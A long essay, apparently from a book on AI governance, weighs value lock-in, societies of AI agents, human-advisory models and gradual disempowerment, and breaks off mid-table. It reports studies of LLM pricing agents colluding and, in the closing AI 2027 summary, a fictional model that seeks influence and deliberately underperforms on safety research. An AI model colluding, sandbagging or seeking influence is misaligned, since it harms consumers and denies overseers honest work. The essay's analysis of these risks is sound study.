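Value lock-in means that one set of values holds power so firmly that no later argument or event can dislodge it. Death has always limited how long rulers could impose their values, and their successors have often changed course. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could remove this limit. An AI can store an exact description of its goals, compare copies of itself to catch any drift, and keep running for millions of years. If such an authority had taken power in 1700 with the moral views common among Europe's governments, it might still be protecting the slave trade.

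Coherent extrapolated volition is partly an answer to this danger, since it aims at the values people would grow into. Goertzel's time limit is another. Plan A relies on many people having many years to argue with capable AIs before anything becomes final, and on superintelligence then helping human governments with whichever philosophical questions have answers.

The scenario's epilogue divides the resources of space among everyone alive, under rules that include bans on slavery and torture. A commenter on *AI 2040* asked what would stop religious believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful forever, arguing that somebody among billions would do it and others would copy them to prove their loyalty. Another commenter expected few people to go that far, and pointed out that mutual tolerance had worked better than religious war. That commenter also suggested a rule against permanent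 commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. The central authority would then have to judge whose faith was informed enough, a role that goes well beyond controlling weapons.

Much then depends on how well the AIs reason about ethics. One of the scenario's authors replied in the same discussion that the AIs might be competent enough to solve nearly all such problems, and that leaving the problems to them is basically the right move. The author conceded that this competence may be very difficult to achieve and may not come by default, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. An AI without it could be perfectly loyal to its builders and still preserve a moral mistake they all shared for as long as the AI lasted.

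## The view that many AI agents will coordinate society between them

Some writers expect superintelligence to be a population of systems with different owners and jobs, which trade with one another and check one another's work. They doubt that any single AI will be in a position to make a moral mistake on everyone's behalf. Markets, contracts and courts would still coordinate society, though AI agents would do most of the work in them. An agent here is an AI that acts for somebody, for example by booking a hotel or signing a lease.

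### Intelligence without a single mind

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI could become superintelligent as a collection of services. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. It might need extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to do this superbly, but it would have no goal beyond translating that text. Other services would design and test new ones when customers needed something that nobody offered. Once services covered nearly every task, including AI research, the whole system would be superintelligent, although no part of it would be in charge. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, and saw the world economy as an existing example of diffuse intelligence.

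Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought the model fitted reality quite well, even though language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. The fit now looks looser, because the leading models are generalists and companies sell them as agents that can work for days on a broad instruction. People want such agents because a broad goal, such as getting richer by whatever means work, can't be ordered from a list of narrow services.

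Genewein and colleagues describe a collective route to superintelligence in which agents of roughly human ability might form "group agents", such as a fully automated corporation, with aims that none of the members has. Human groups outdo individuals because their members work in parallel and specialise. Today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, since their specialists are often the same general model with different instructions. Nobody knows how much near-identical copies can gain from dividing up the work. If they can gain a lot, the resources saved could be used for more agents and finer specialisation, and the group would keep improving without any member becoming cleverer.

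A group of AI agents could be organized as a company rather than a market. Human companies have layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others, but an AI chief executive could talk to every employee.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect intelligence to grow the way a city does. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they served. Evans and his colleagues see something similar inside today's models, which begin to produce arguments between different points of view when developers reward them only for correct answers. Models became more accurate when researchers prompted more of this debate.

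That is good evidence that debate improves reasoning, but it has little bearing on who will hold power. If one model can contain a whole debate, one company can own all the debaters. A million cooperating copies of a model with a single owner would be a collective superintelligence, and they would make that owner a singleton if nobody could overrule it. Power will stay divided only if the agents have separate owners with separate interests.

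### Bargains that people can't afford to make

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle matters without a regulator. Bargaining usually costs too much for this to happen. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay Krier wrote while leading a policy team at Google DeepMind, argues that AI agents could reduce that cost to almost nothing.

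Suppose a factory would gain $900 from a week of night work, and the noise would cost each of 100 residents $6 in lost sleep. The residents have a right to quiet, so the factory needs their consent. The total harm would be $600, leaving a surplus of $300. But if reading the contract, going to meetings and haggling cost $5 per resident, bargaining costs $500, which is more than the surplus, so nobody makes a deal.

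If agents do the bargaining for 5 cents per resident, the total cost is $5, which leaves $295 to share. The factory might cover that $5 and pay each resident $7.50, which would leave each resident $1.50 better off and the factory $145 better off.

Krier expects agents to make huge numbers of small deals like this. If a child on a street has asthma, the family's agent could quote delivery lorries a higher price for driving past, and each lorry's agent would pay it or find another route. A neighbour going to hospital in labour would pay nothing. A blanket ban would treat both journeys alike. Krier shares Hayek's view that no planner knows enough about local circumstances to do better.

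Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, hopes agents will be people's "faithful representatives". Their loyalty may depend on who supplies them. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists on markets with AI agents, argues that much depends on whether agents operate within one platform or across several. A shopping site that supplies its customers' agents, for example, also has an interest in what those customers buy.

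Even free bargaining wouldn't decide who starts with which rights. If the factory had a right to make noise, the residents would have to pay it at least $900 to stop, which they wouldn't do because quiet is worth only $600 to them. The night shift would run whoever held the right, but the residents would be $150 better off if they held it and $600 worse off if the factory did. Krier accepts that agents can't settle this, and would leave it to existing law and democratic politics.

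### Why some good deals would still fail

Low bargaining costs don't make people honest about their losses. One resident who loses $6 can ask for $50, and the deal can still go ahead, because the total is only $644 if the others ask for what they lose. But if all 100 residents ask for $3 more than they lose, the total is $900, and the $5 of bargaining costs makes the deal impossible. A loyal agent might skilfully exaggerate its owner's losses.

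In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal between a buyer and a seller who each know privately what a deal is worth to them. The proof assumes that neither can be sure that a deal makes sense, that both are free to walk away and will lie when it pays, and that nobody outside adds money.

Suppose the factory has just one neighbour. Its gain from night work could be anything from nothing to $1,000, and so could the neighbour's loss, with every amount equally likely. Even the best procedure produces a deal only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least $250. That happens in 28 per cent of cases, although a deal would be worthwhile in 50 per cent. The procedure still captures 84 per cent of the possible gains, because the deals it misses are the least valuable ones.

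Faster computers don't remove this obstacle, because it comes from information people keep to themselves. An agent that could infer everyone's true losses from their behaviour might overcome it, but few residents would want the factory to have such an agent.

Krier proposes that residents form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single offer with a common price. He argues that exaggerating would then gain a resident nothing and could make the deal fail. But a common price has to satisfy whoever needs the most. If one household has a newborn and loses $20, paying everybody $20 would cost $2,000 and the factory would give up, although the residents' losses add up to only $614. Letting the majority overrule that household would save the deal but pay the household less than it loses. Krier also suggests charging people a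 percentage of whatever they claim. That would discourage exaggeration, but the family with the newborn would pay the highest charge even if its claim was honest.

### Better agents and deeper pockets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to negotiate with one another far more often than people could. For example, if two assistants were trying to book the same holiday flat, one could give way in return for credit to spend on something its user cares about more. They warn that frequent negotiation could widen inequality, and cite an early study in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users.

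Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes an experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who each received $100, for a week in December 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that stronger models negotiated better prices and that people with weaker agents did not know they were losing out. The stakes were small and the traders were colleagues, so the experiment is a poor guide to how large the gap between stronger and weaker agents would be in a housing market.

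Krier expects competition to drive out bad agents, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But people can abandon a bad agent only if they notice that it is bad. Phones are also a misleading comparison, because a person negotiating through an agent does worse when the other side has a better one, which isn't true of phone calls. Krier's proposal that governments give people vouchers for agents, much as they provide public defenders, would help more. Krier recognises that vouchers would not remove the effects of wealth, since a resident who needs cash this week may accept very little money for losing sleep, however good her agent is.

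### Agents that collude, and agents that can't cooperate

AI agents that sell things may learn to keep prices high without anyone asking them to. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), older pricing programs often needed long training before they could do this, and competitors could exploit them. Language models are a more plausible threat because they are already trained.

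In simulations for *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that took future profits into account kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level when both used the model DeepSeek-R1, and 57 per cent above it when both used a closed commercial model. Giving one seller a larger model did not stop this, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Telling the agents not to collude lowered prices to about 29 per cent below the competitive level.

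Plain instructions can break up a cartel of AI agents, but sellers write those instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers used software to tune agents' instructions to increase the agents' profits. The agents learned to collude more steadily, even in markets that weren't used in the tuning. A company could therefore join a cartel without anyone there intending it.

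Drexler argued that collusion among AIs is fragile. It gets harder as the AIs become more numerous and more varied in their knowledge and roles, and when a single defector can spoil it. He was writing about question-answering systems that could each work without memory of earlier rounds. His argument is more reassuring about AI auditors than about AIs that run shops, because shops face the same rivals every day and can see their prices, and Drexler listed repeated, visible decisions among the conditions that help collusion.

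Much larger groups of agents have instead struggled to cooperate. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents by March 2026, though only about 12 per cent were active in the period that Yee and Sharma studied. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) reports that they found agents taking on specialised roles and developing norms, but succeeding at cooperative tasks only 6.7 per cent of the time. Ruan also checked the wider network of agents around Moltbook for 64 functions that he thinks a viable society's institutions must perform. He found at most 19 per cent of them, and nothing that coordinated one institution with another.

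The Moltbook agents had no common employer, so their failures don't show that agents in general can't work together. Eight months later, the 1,000 or so agents that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated built their prototype operating system. Models had improved in the meantime, but the contrast suggests that organisation matters at least as much as numbers. Enforcement matters too, because the agents at Paglieri and colleagues' simulated conference developed a norm against cheating but had no way to punish cheats.

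Agents can act faster than people, but they can also fail together. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers blame on automated trading programs reacting to one another. To limit such damage, Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping agents' markets partly separate from the ordinary economy, perhaps with a special currency that people could exchange for money only under supervision. Complete separation would make the markets useless, because agents couldn't do things like rent a real flat for a tenant. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents will join the existing economy by default, and that no company or government could prevent this alone.

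### AIs that check other AIs

Evans and colleagues think institutions are a better way to govern billions of agents than correcting each one through human feedback. A courtroom works because the roles of judge, lawyer and juror are well defined, whoever fills them. They want governments to build AIs with different duties that check one another and companies' AIs. A labour department's AI might examine a firm's hiring system for discrimination, and a court's AI might test whether a ministry's risk scores meet constitutional standards. Otherwise, they warn, financial regulators will have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI trading platforms that collude.

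*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats the most influential AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and companies. It argues that each of the four should restrain the others so that none dominates.

| | How it can restrain AI | How AI can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Refuse to use it | Manipulate their choices, wear down their attention |
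| The state | Pass laws, ban systems, switch them off | Outpace regulation, undermine trust with misinformation |
| Companies | Control its training data, limit its abilities | Automate their decisions, disrupt their markets |

The public has already restrained the use of an algorithm at least once. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade pupils whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and a public outcry forced the government to abandon it.

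The right-hand column is less convincing as a system of checks. A court checks a president by striking down an unlawful order, but an AI that spreads misinformation about a government isn't holding it to account. *The Digital Gorilla* makes a stronger case for its two layers of human rules. Central bodies would audit AI systems and keep them out of decisions such as criminal sentencing. Local communities could refuse a system entirely, and any authority it was given would expire unless somebody renewed it.

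The audits that Evans and colleagues propose are closer to real checks, but they depend on the auditor being different from the system it audits. If a ministry and a court rent the same model, their AIs may share a blind spot or a hidden loyalty. Drexler's conditions suggest that the court should choose a model with a different developer and history. Somebody must also have the power to act on what the court's AI finds.

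### Whether many would stay many

People who hold this view think many systems are safer than one ruler mainly because each mistake does less harm. If your agent misjudges what you want, you can correct or replace it while other people's agents keep working. Krier describes millions of these relationships between people and their agents as a huge parallel experiment, and contrasts them with a single central AI, whose failure would be catastrophic. Evans and colleagues add a principle from the American founders, that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself.

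But bargaining can't stop someone who wants to release a deadly disease. Krier leaves preventing this to the state, along with enforcing agents' contracts, so his society of agents still needs an authority with final control over force. He expects automation to make that authority leaner and more effective, so it matters more who can check its power.

Competition might also end with one winner, because better agents earn more money, which buys the computing power for even better agents. Suppose two companies start out equal, and in each round of trading and reinvestment one grows by 10 per cent and the other by 7. After 25 rounds the first is about twice as large. If a round takes a year, rivals have 25 years to copy the leader and governments have as long to break it up, but if agents complete a round every two weeks, the same gap opens within a year. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want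 public investment and competition law to prevent this, but both move only as fast as legislatures and courts. After a large software explosion, the leading company might not need to win in the market.

The strongest AIs might also choose to stop competing. If bargaining takes them almost no effort, they could agree on a joint policy for everything that matters to them and, like the AIs in Plan A, form a singleton, even though each began by representing a different person. If they kept competing, people could still lose influence in markets where agents did nearly all the buying and selling.

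## The view that humans should decide and AI should advise

Many political philosophers and Pope Leo XIV think people should keep authority over public decisions no matter how capable AI becomes. AI could advise officials and carry out their orders, and perhaps make minor decisions that people could overturn. Plan A, by contrast, would give AI final control over force, and a society of AI agents might leave people with little influence.

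Some people hold this view because they doubt that AI will ever be wise or safe enough to rule. That reason would no longer apply if AI became good enough, so others have looked for reasons that would hold even then.

### Knowing better and being in charge

A dietician may know exactly what you should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control your diet. As Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "she knows better" to "she may give orders" the expert/boss fallacy. This fallacy is central to his objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most.

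In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher sets out the reasoning that Estlund rejects. Some political outcomes are better than others, and some people are better at recognising them. If good outcomes give a government legitimacy, meaning the right to rule, then giving those people power makes it more legitimate. Estlund answers that a government must also be able to justify its procedures in terms that the people it governs can understand and accept. People may also reasonably distrust any group that claims to know best.

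AI makes the case for expert rule harder to dismiss. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of people has the knowledge and virtue needed to rule as guardians. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, and a well-aligned one might have something like the virtue. Estlund's objection holds up better because it doesn't depend on the experts lacking either.

The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a theory more favourable to experts, in which an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. A captain follows a harbour pilot's directions because pilots get ships in safely, even if she doesn't know how they do it. An AI could earn authority in the same way, but only if people could judge its record for themselves. That would be easier if the AI ran a water supply than if it decided court cases, because nobody has a list of correct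 verdicts to check its decisions against.

### Reasons that citizens can check

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government organised around computer algorithms, which limit how far people can take part in decisions or understand them. In his account, it arises without a machine seizing power, as officials adopt one useful system after another, each for good reasons, until nobody can follow how the government decides.

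Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is room, so books may sit beside kettles. This wastes less space than sorting by type, and the workers know why the company does it, but they can't find anything without the software. That hardly matters in a warehouse, but Danaher thinks it would in a tax office or a court, because a government needs people's participation and understanding to have the right to coerce them.

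Danaher argues that people must be able to examine and criticise the factors that a system uses, though they needn't understand every detail. He thinks it isn't enough to know roughly what the system does, for example that it picks out likely tax evaders.

The philosopher Seth Lazar reaches a similar conclusion by asking what makes power acceptable. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that those who govern must pursue good ends, follow proper rules and have the right to govern. Their competence helps mainly with the first condition. Any reasonably competent citizen must also be able to find out whether the government meets the other two.

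Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter wardens by a secret lottery and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up a bottle you didn't drop. The town did appoint her, but you can't find that out, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. An AI whose rulings were fair but impossible to check would have the same problem.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opaque government loses legitimacy only because it leads to violations of people's rights and of the government's duties to them, not because understanding matters in itself. This is a serious challenge to Danaher, since human officials can't fully explain their own judgements either. But citizens who can't follow a decision may be unable to tell whether it violated their rights.

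An AI might also have good reasons that can't yet justify political decisions. The philosopher John Rawls held that a government must justify its constitution's essentials by reasons all reasonable citizens can accept. According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), these reasons draw on common sense and uncontroversial science, and exclude any one group's religion or philosophy. If a superintelligence discovered a better moral theory, on Rawls's view it would have to persuade people of the theory before anyone rebuilt the constitution around it, even if the delay did harm.

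### A kind master

Republican liberty, a view associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, defines freedom as non-domination. In Pettit's terms, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, whether or not it does so. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes, but he is unfree because his master could stop him at any moment.

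Interference and domination can therefore each exist without the other. A man with a drinking problem may be grateful to a friend who locks the drinks cupboard. A law that citizens made and can repeal may restrict them without dominating them. A benevolent AI with final authority might leave everyone alone for decades, but it would still dominate them because it would keep the power to stop them.

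The philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms could reduce domination. As Hamilton reports, they reason that an algorithm has no will, so it can't be a master, and that it removes the discretion that lets an official favour friends. Their argument suits a fixed formula for parking fines better than an agent that makes its own plans for days at a time. They also add the condition that citizens must have equal influence over the people who run the system.

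If an AI decides instead of advising, the people who built it may be the ones in control. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, a 2025 paper, gives the example of an AI personal assistant that refuses to buy you meat. The paper argues that if this is coercion, the people who chose the assistant's values are coercing you, and the AI is only their means of doing it.

### Taking part, and answering for the result

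Lazar thinks that making fewer mistakes wouldn't be enough to justify replacing democratic government with an AI system. He values collective self-determination, which means that people jointly shape the terms on which they live, and a society whose members treat one another as equals. People in a working democracy are already governing themselves as equals, so democracy is more than a tool for producing these goods.

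One vote among millions gives nobody much control, and bad laws can kill. Lazar accepts that a good enough result could justify undemocratic power, though something would still be lost. The result could justify that power only if no other, less objectionable method would achieve something comparably good. An AI adviser is an obvious candidate, since people would get the machine's knowledge without giving it power. This may be the best practical argument for keeping AI in an advisory role, provided that advice achieves nearly as much as control.

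The last argument is that someone must be accountable for a decision. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into openness, a duty to justify oneself, and the possibility of sanctions. Developers could make an AI publish its reasoning and respond to a tribunal, but it is unclear what would count as punishing it. Retraining it might prevent another mistake without holding anyone responsible for the first.

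Leo XIV has made this a central theme. In his address to AI experts on 30 October, which the Vatican published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he called machines tools, not persons, and opposed giving them rights or legal personality. He warned that people harmed by an AI would then have to confront "a faceless entity", in the translation in Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. Companies are already legal persons that their victims can sue, but a court can also pursue a company's directors. An AI with its own bank account might pay damages without anybody having to explain what went wrong.

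He said that some decisions must never be delegated, and that decisions affecting life, liberty and the use of force must remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He also urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Never delegating a decision is slightly different from keeping it under human control. A police system that detained people unless an officer intervened would be under human control in a sense, but the police would still have delegated the decision to detain.

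He doesn't reject AI in government altogether. According to *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (2026), he had told lawmakers in August to guide innovation rather than hinder it, and to make sure no single ideology or interest dictates the values built into AI. He considers the lack of effective institutions, especially international ones, perhaps the most urgent problem, because many of the ethical principles are already known.

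### Following a law from problem to vote

People who want AI to advise also propose ways to use it. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse say that tools for establishing facts, making deals and advising on decisions should be in wide use before AI research accelerates. A paper by Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali proposes keeping language models out of formal democratic decisions but using them to strengthen public debate, according to MINT Research, Lazar's group.

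Suppose 400 people, most of them old, die each summer in overheated top-floor flats. An AI that compares death records with weather data finds the pattern. Legislators decide whether to take up the problem, since others also need their time.

An AI forecaster then estimates what each remedy would achieve and cost. Shutters on 500,000 flats would prevent 150 deaths and cost £60 million a year, or £10 a month for each flat. Opening cooled public rooms during heatwaves would prevent 40 deaths and cost £5 million.

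Few tenants have time to read the proposals, so each has a personal delegate, an AI that knows her circumstances. It tells her that her rent might rise, asks what she thinks and sends in her answer. If 200,000 delegates send replies, the committee will need another AI to summarise them. Legislators would be wise to read a random sample of the originals, in case the summary leaves out awkward opinions.

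Landlords and tenants disagree about who should pay. An AI mediator, of a kind researchers have already tried with small groups, looks for terms both could accept. It suggests a public loan for the landlords and a limit of £5 a month on rent increases. Neither side likes the proposal much, but both prefer it to another year of argument.

During the debate, a member claims that rents will go up by £40 a month. An AI fact-checker finds within minutes that the figure comes from a study of air conditioning, not shutters. Another system drafts the bill and finds that it conflicts with a law protecting historic façades. The members decide whether the bill or the existing law should take precedence.

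Before the vote, the members know that shutters would save 110 more lives a year than cooled rooms and cost £55 million more, which is £500,000 for each extra life saved. No forecast can determine whether tenants and landlords should bear that cost. The members vote under their own names, and their constituents can remove them at the next election.

But AI has influenced much of what happened before the vote. If the forecaster's list of options leaves out planting trees, nobody will vote on it. Members who want to keep control therefore have to question the list as well as choose from it.

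### A century in a decade

The bill might take 18 months to pass. If technology were changing ten times as fast as it does now, 15 years' worth of change would happen in the meantime, and the shutters might be obsolete before the vote.

This mismatch is the strongest objection to leaving decisions with people. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI research effort has been growing at least 25-fold a year. They think that if this growth continued once AI matched human researchers, it would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

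To show what this might be like, they imagine everything since 1925 happening ten times as fast. Only three months separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the administration would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

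Technology would advance faster, but human thought and parliamentary timetables would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technical progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Better advice would help, but people would still have to understand it and agree on what to do. A government that let AI decide could act sooner, and its rivals might feel forced to copy it.

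The objection is weaker if technology spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Even in a decade of very fast change, not every decision would be urgent. A new kind of computer chip, for example, wouldn't require a quick rewrite of inheritance law. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare before the acceleration begins, and they don't conclude that AI should rule.

### An adviser who is always right

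Even with plenty of time, people might stop making real decisions. Suppose a minister answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, her AI adviser answers 95 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 questions, and the adviser will be right on 19 of them. When she overrules it, she will be wrong about five times in six. If the adviser gets 99 right, she will be wrong about 24 times in 25.

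A human who makes the final decision would be blamed more for a disaster if she had followed her own judgement than if she had followed the machine's advice. Before long she would probably approve whatever it recommended. Chess players already do better when they defer to the computer, so Danaher warns that giving everybody an AI partner might hasten algocracy, or rule by algorithms.

This reasoning applies only to questions that have a right answer. How many deaths shutters would prevent is such a question, but whether £500,000 is too much to spend on saving a life may not be. An adviser could still answer the second question, perhaps by predicting what voters would think after long reflection. If legislators got used to accepting such predictions, they would be handing over the judgement that supporters of this view most want people to keep.

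### Keeping the decision in human hands

Governments can do some of the work in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres among democratic countries, removing rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI, and starting to design institutions for new questions, such as who may claim resources in space. Some agreements, including any to share power after AGI, may be possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. But lawmakers would be writing rules for situations they can barely imagine, which is a reason to prefer standing bodies with broad powers to detailed codes.

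Humans could also slow some decisions, for example by requiring a delay before anyone deploys a new kind of weapon. But putting off the shutters by one summer would mean 150 avoidable deaths, so delay makes most sense for decisions that nobody could reverse. In an arms race, rival countries would have to wait too.

As a further safeguard, a parliament could have AIs from different developers look for faults in one another's advice, like the auditors that Evans and colleagues propose. This wouldn't stop legislators from deferring to the AIs, though, because they would all agree whenever they were all correct.

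Reserving certain choices for people addresses deference more directly, but a right to human review may not be enough. A 1995 European directive gave people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Danaher points out that a reviewer who can't understand the system will have to rely on experts who can, which brings back rule by experts. A stricter rule would let the AI organise the evidence but forbid it to recommend a result. A jury could then use the AI to find a contradiction in a witness's testimony without learning what verdict the AI would reach. Defenders of this rule would have to accept that such juries might make more mistakes than the AI.

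### If the AI were perfect

If an AI were perfectly benevolent and competent, worries about bad advice and hidden loyalties would disappear. So would much of the argument from answerability, since there would be no wrongs to answer for, though people would still have to answer for their choice to put the AI in charge.

Even if an AI were perfect, the demand for reasons that citizens can check would still be justified, because they couldn't tell that it was perfect. It could explain its decisions in simple terms, but a skilled deceiver could give explanations that sounded just as good. If opacity matters only when it leads to violations of rights, however, nobody would have grounds to complain about a perfect AI.

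The non-domination objection still applies to a perfect AI ruler on Pettit's definition, which concerns what a ruler could do rather than what it is likely to do. Lazar rejects that definition, arguing that nobody can remove every possibility of interference and that trying to would be undesirable. He counts only wrongful interference and the risk of it as losses of liberty. A perfect AI would pose no such risk, so his objections to its rule would have to be based on equality and self-government.

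The value of people taking part in their own government does not depend on the AI having faults, so a better AI would not reduce it. How much that value should count is a separate question. Many people would give up some welfare to govern themselves, but fewer would do so if it meant millions of avoidable deaths.

Rost assessed a superintelligence with limited powers against six requirements for good government and found that it failed four. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by keeping the system within its remit and helping society cope if it broke down. Fixing the other two, incomprehensible reasons and domination, would require new political theory. Rost also warns that checks which normally work independently would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system.

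Estlund's objection also stands, but citizens could meet it by voting to give the AI authority. On Lazar's account, they would have to know what they were authorising and be able to withdraw their consent. The arguments that still stand are therefore strongest against giving an AI final authority, and much weaker against an AI that people can overrule and dismiss. A perfectly benevolent AI might accept all these arguments and decline to rule. But if it could change its mind and rule after all, people would govern themselves only with its permission, like a slave whose master lets him do as he likes.

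## The view that authority will pass to AI without being granted

Whether an AI should have final authority matters only if somebody gets to choose. Some writers expect that nobody will, or that the choice will come after people have already lost power. People might replace one another with machines one job at a time, until they have little influence left. They might trust an AI that is secretly working against them. Or a few people might use AI to take power from everyone else.

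### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote and choose what to buy, but it may matter more that firms and states can't function without people's work. A company that needs staff has to offer wages they will accept, and a government that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly. Nobody has seen how institutions behave when they don't need people, so it is easy to overlook how much this need protects us.

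AI could remove the need for human work without anyone intending it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work, there may be no other work for them to move to. A firm that insists on human approval for every investment will lose business to one that lets AI decide. Young people will stop training for professions they expect AI to take over, which will give employers another reason to automate those professions.

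For over a century, about 60 per cent of US national output has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. What firms produce therefore depends mostly on what people want and can afford. If wages dwindled, firms would produce more data centres and other goods for AI-run companies, and less for households. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the harsher one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

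Culture has depended on people too. A creed that ruined everyone who held it would eventually run out of believers, and this has limited how harmful creeds can become. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep such a creed alive without human believers. One small precedent is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Articles about Sydney became part of the text that later models learned from, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is weak evidence about ideologies, but it shows a pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily.

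Governments depend on people to pay taxes, provide policing and defence, and apply the law. Even a dictator needs officers to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. AI could take over all of these roles and also help a government predict protests and stop them before they grow.

### A state that can do without its citizens' taxes

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Such governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think taxes on AI companies could have the same effect.

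In a hypothetical country, the government raises $100 billion a year, $90 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending and the rest from four AI companies. Workers who oppose a new law strike for five weeks, about a tenth of the year, and pay a tenth less tax. The government loses $9 billion, or 9 per cent of its revenue, and reconsiders the law.

Twenty years later AI does most of the work. The government now raises $300 billion, $285 billion in equal shares from the four companies and $15 billion from people. The same strike costs it $1.5 billion, or 0.5 per cent of its revenue. If one of the companies threatened to move abroad, the government would stand to lose nearly a quarter of it.

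Citizens in this country can still vote, and they may be richer than before because the government can afford to pay everyone a generous income. But they now depend on the state for that income, and the state has lost one of its main reasons to serve them because it no longer depends on them. Redistribution solves the economic problem only if the government goes on serving them anyway.

Losses in one area can speed up losses in others. The four companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to win lighter rules and a better public image. Voters might then ask the state to control what AI tells people, but a state with that power could also use it to silence its critics. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that the economy, culture and government would keep one another in check.

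Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway has earned a lot from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy long before it found any. Strong institutions might survive the change to AI in the same way. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army, and a fully automated state would not need its citizens even for these jobs.

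### The story of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster loss of control. The scenario is a month-by-month forecast, based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, that follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and his colleagues stress that the forecast is far less certain after 2026.

OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can do AI research. In March 2027 it adopts a design in which models think in long strings of numbers instead of English. This makes the models more capable, but people can no longer read their reasoning. By September the company is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. With them, it makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. It also puts Agent-4 in charge of its computer security, since no human is as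 good at the job.

Agent-4 doesn't share its makers' aims. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the trainers often couldn't tell honesty from the appearance of it. Its goals are to continue its research and gain influence, regardless of what people want. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to its workings makes it better at some safety research, which suggests it had been doing that work badly on purpose. A whistleblower tells the press, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee OpenBrain.

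The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In the first of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. People then make several more decisions that each give the AI more influence.

| Date | Decision | What the AI gains |
|---|---|---|
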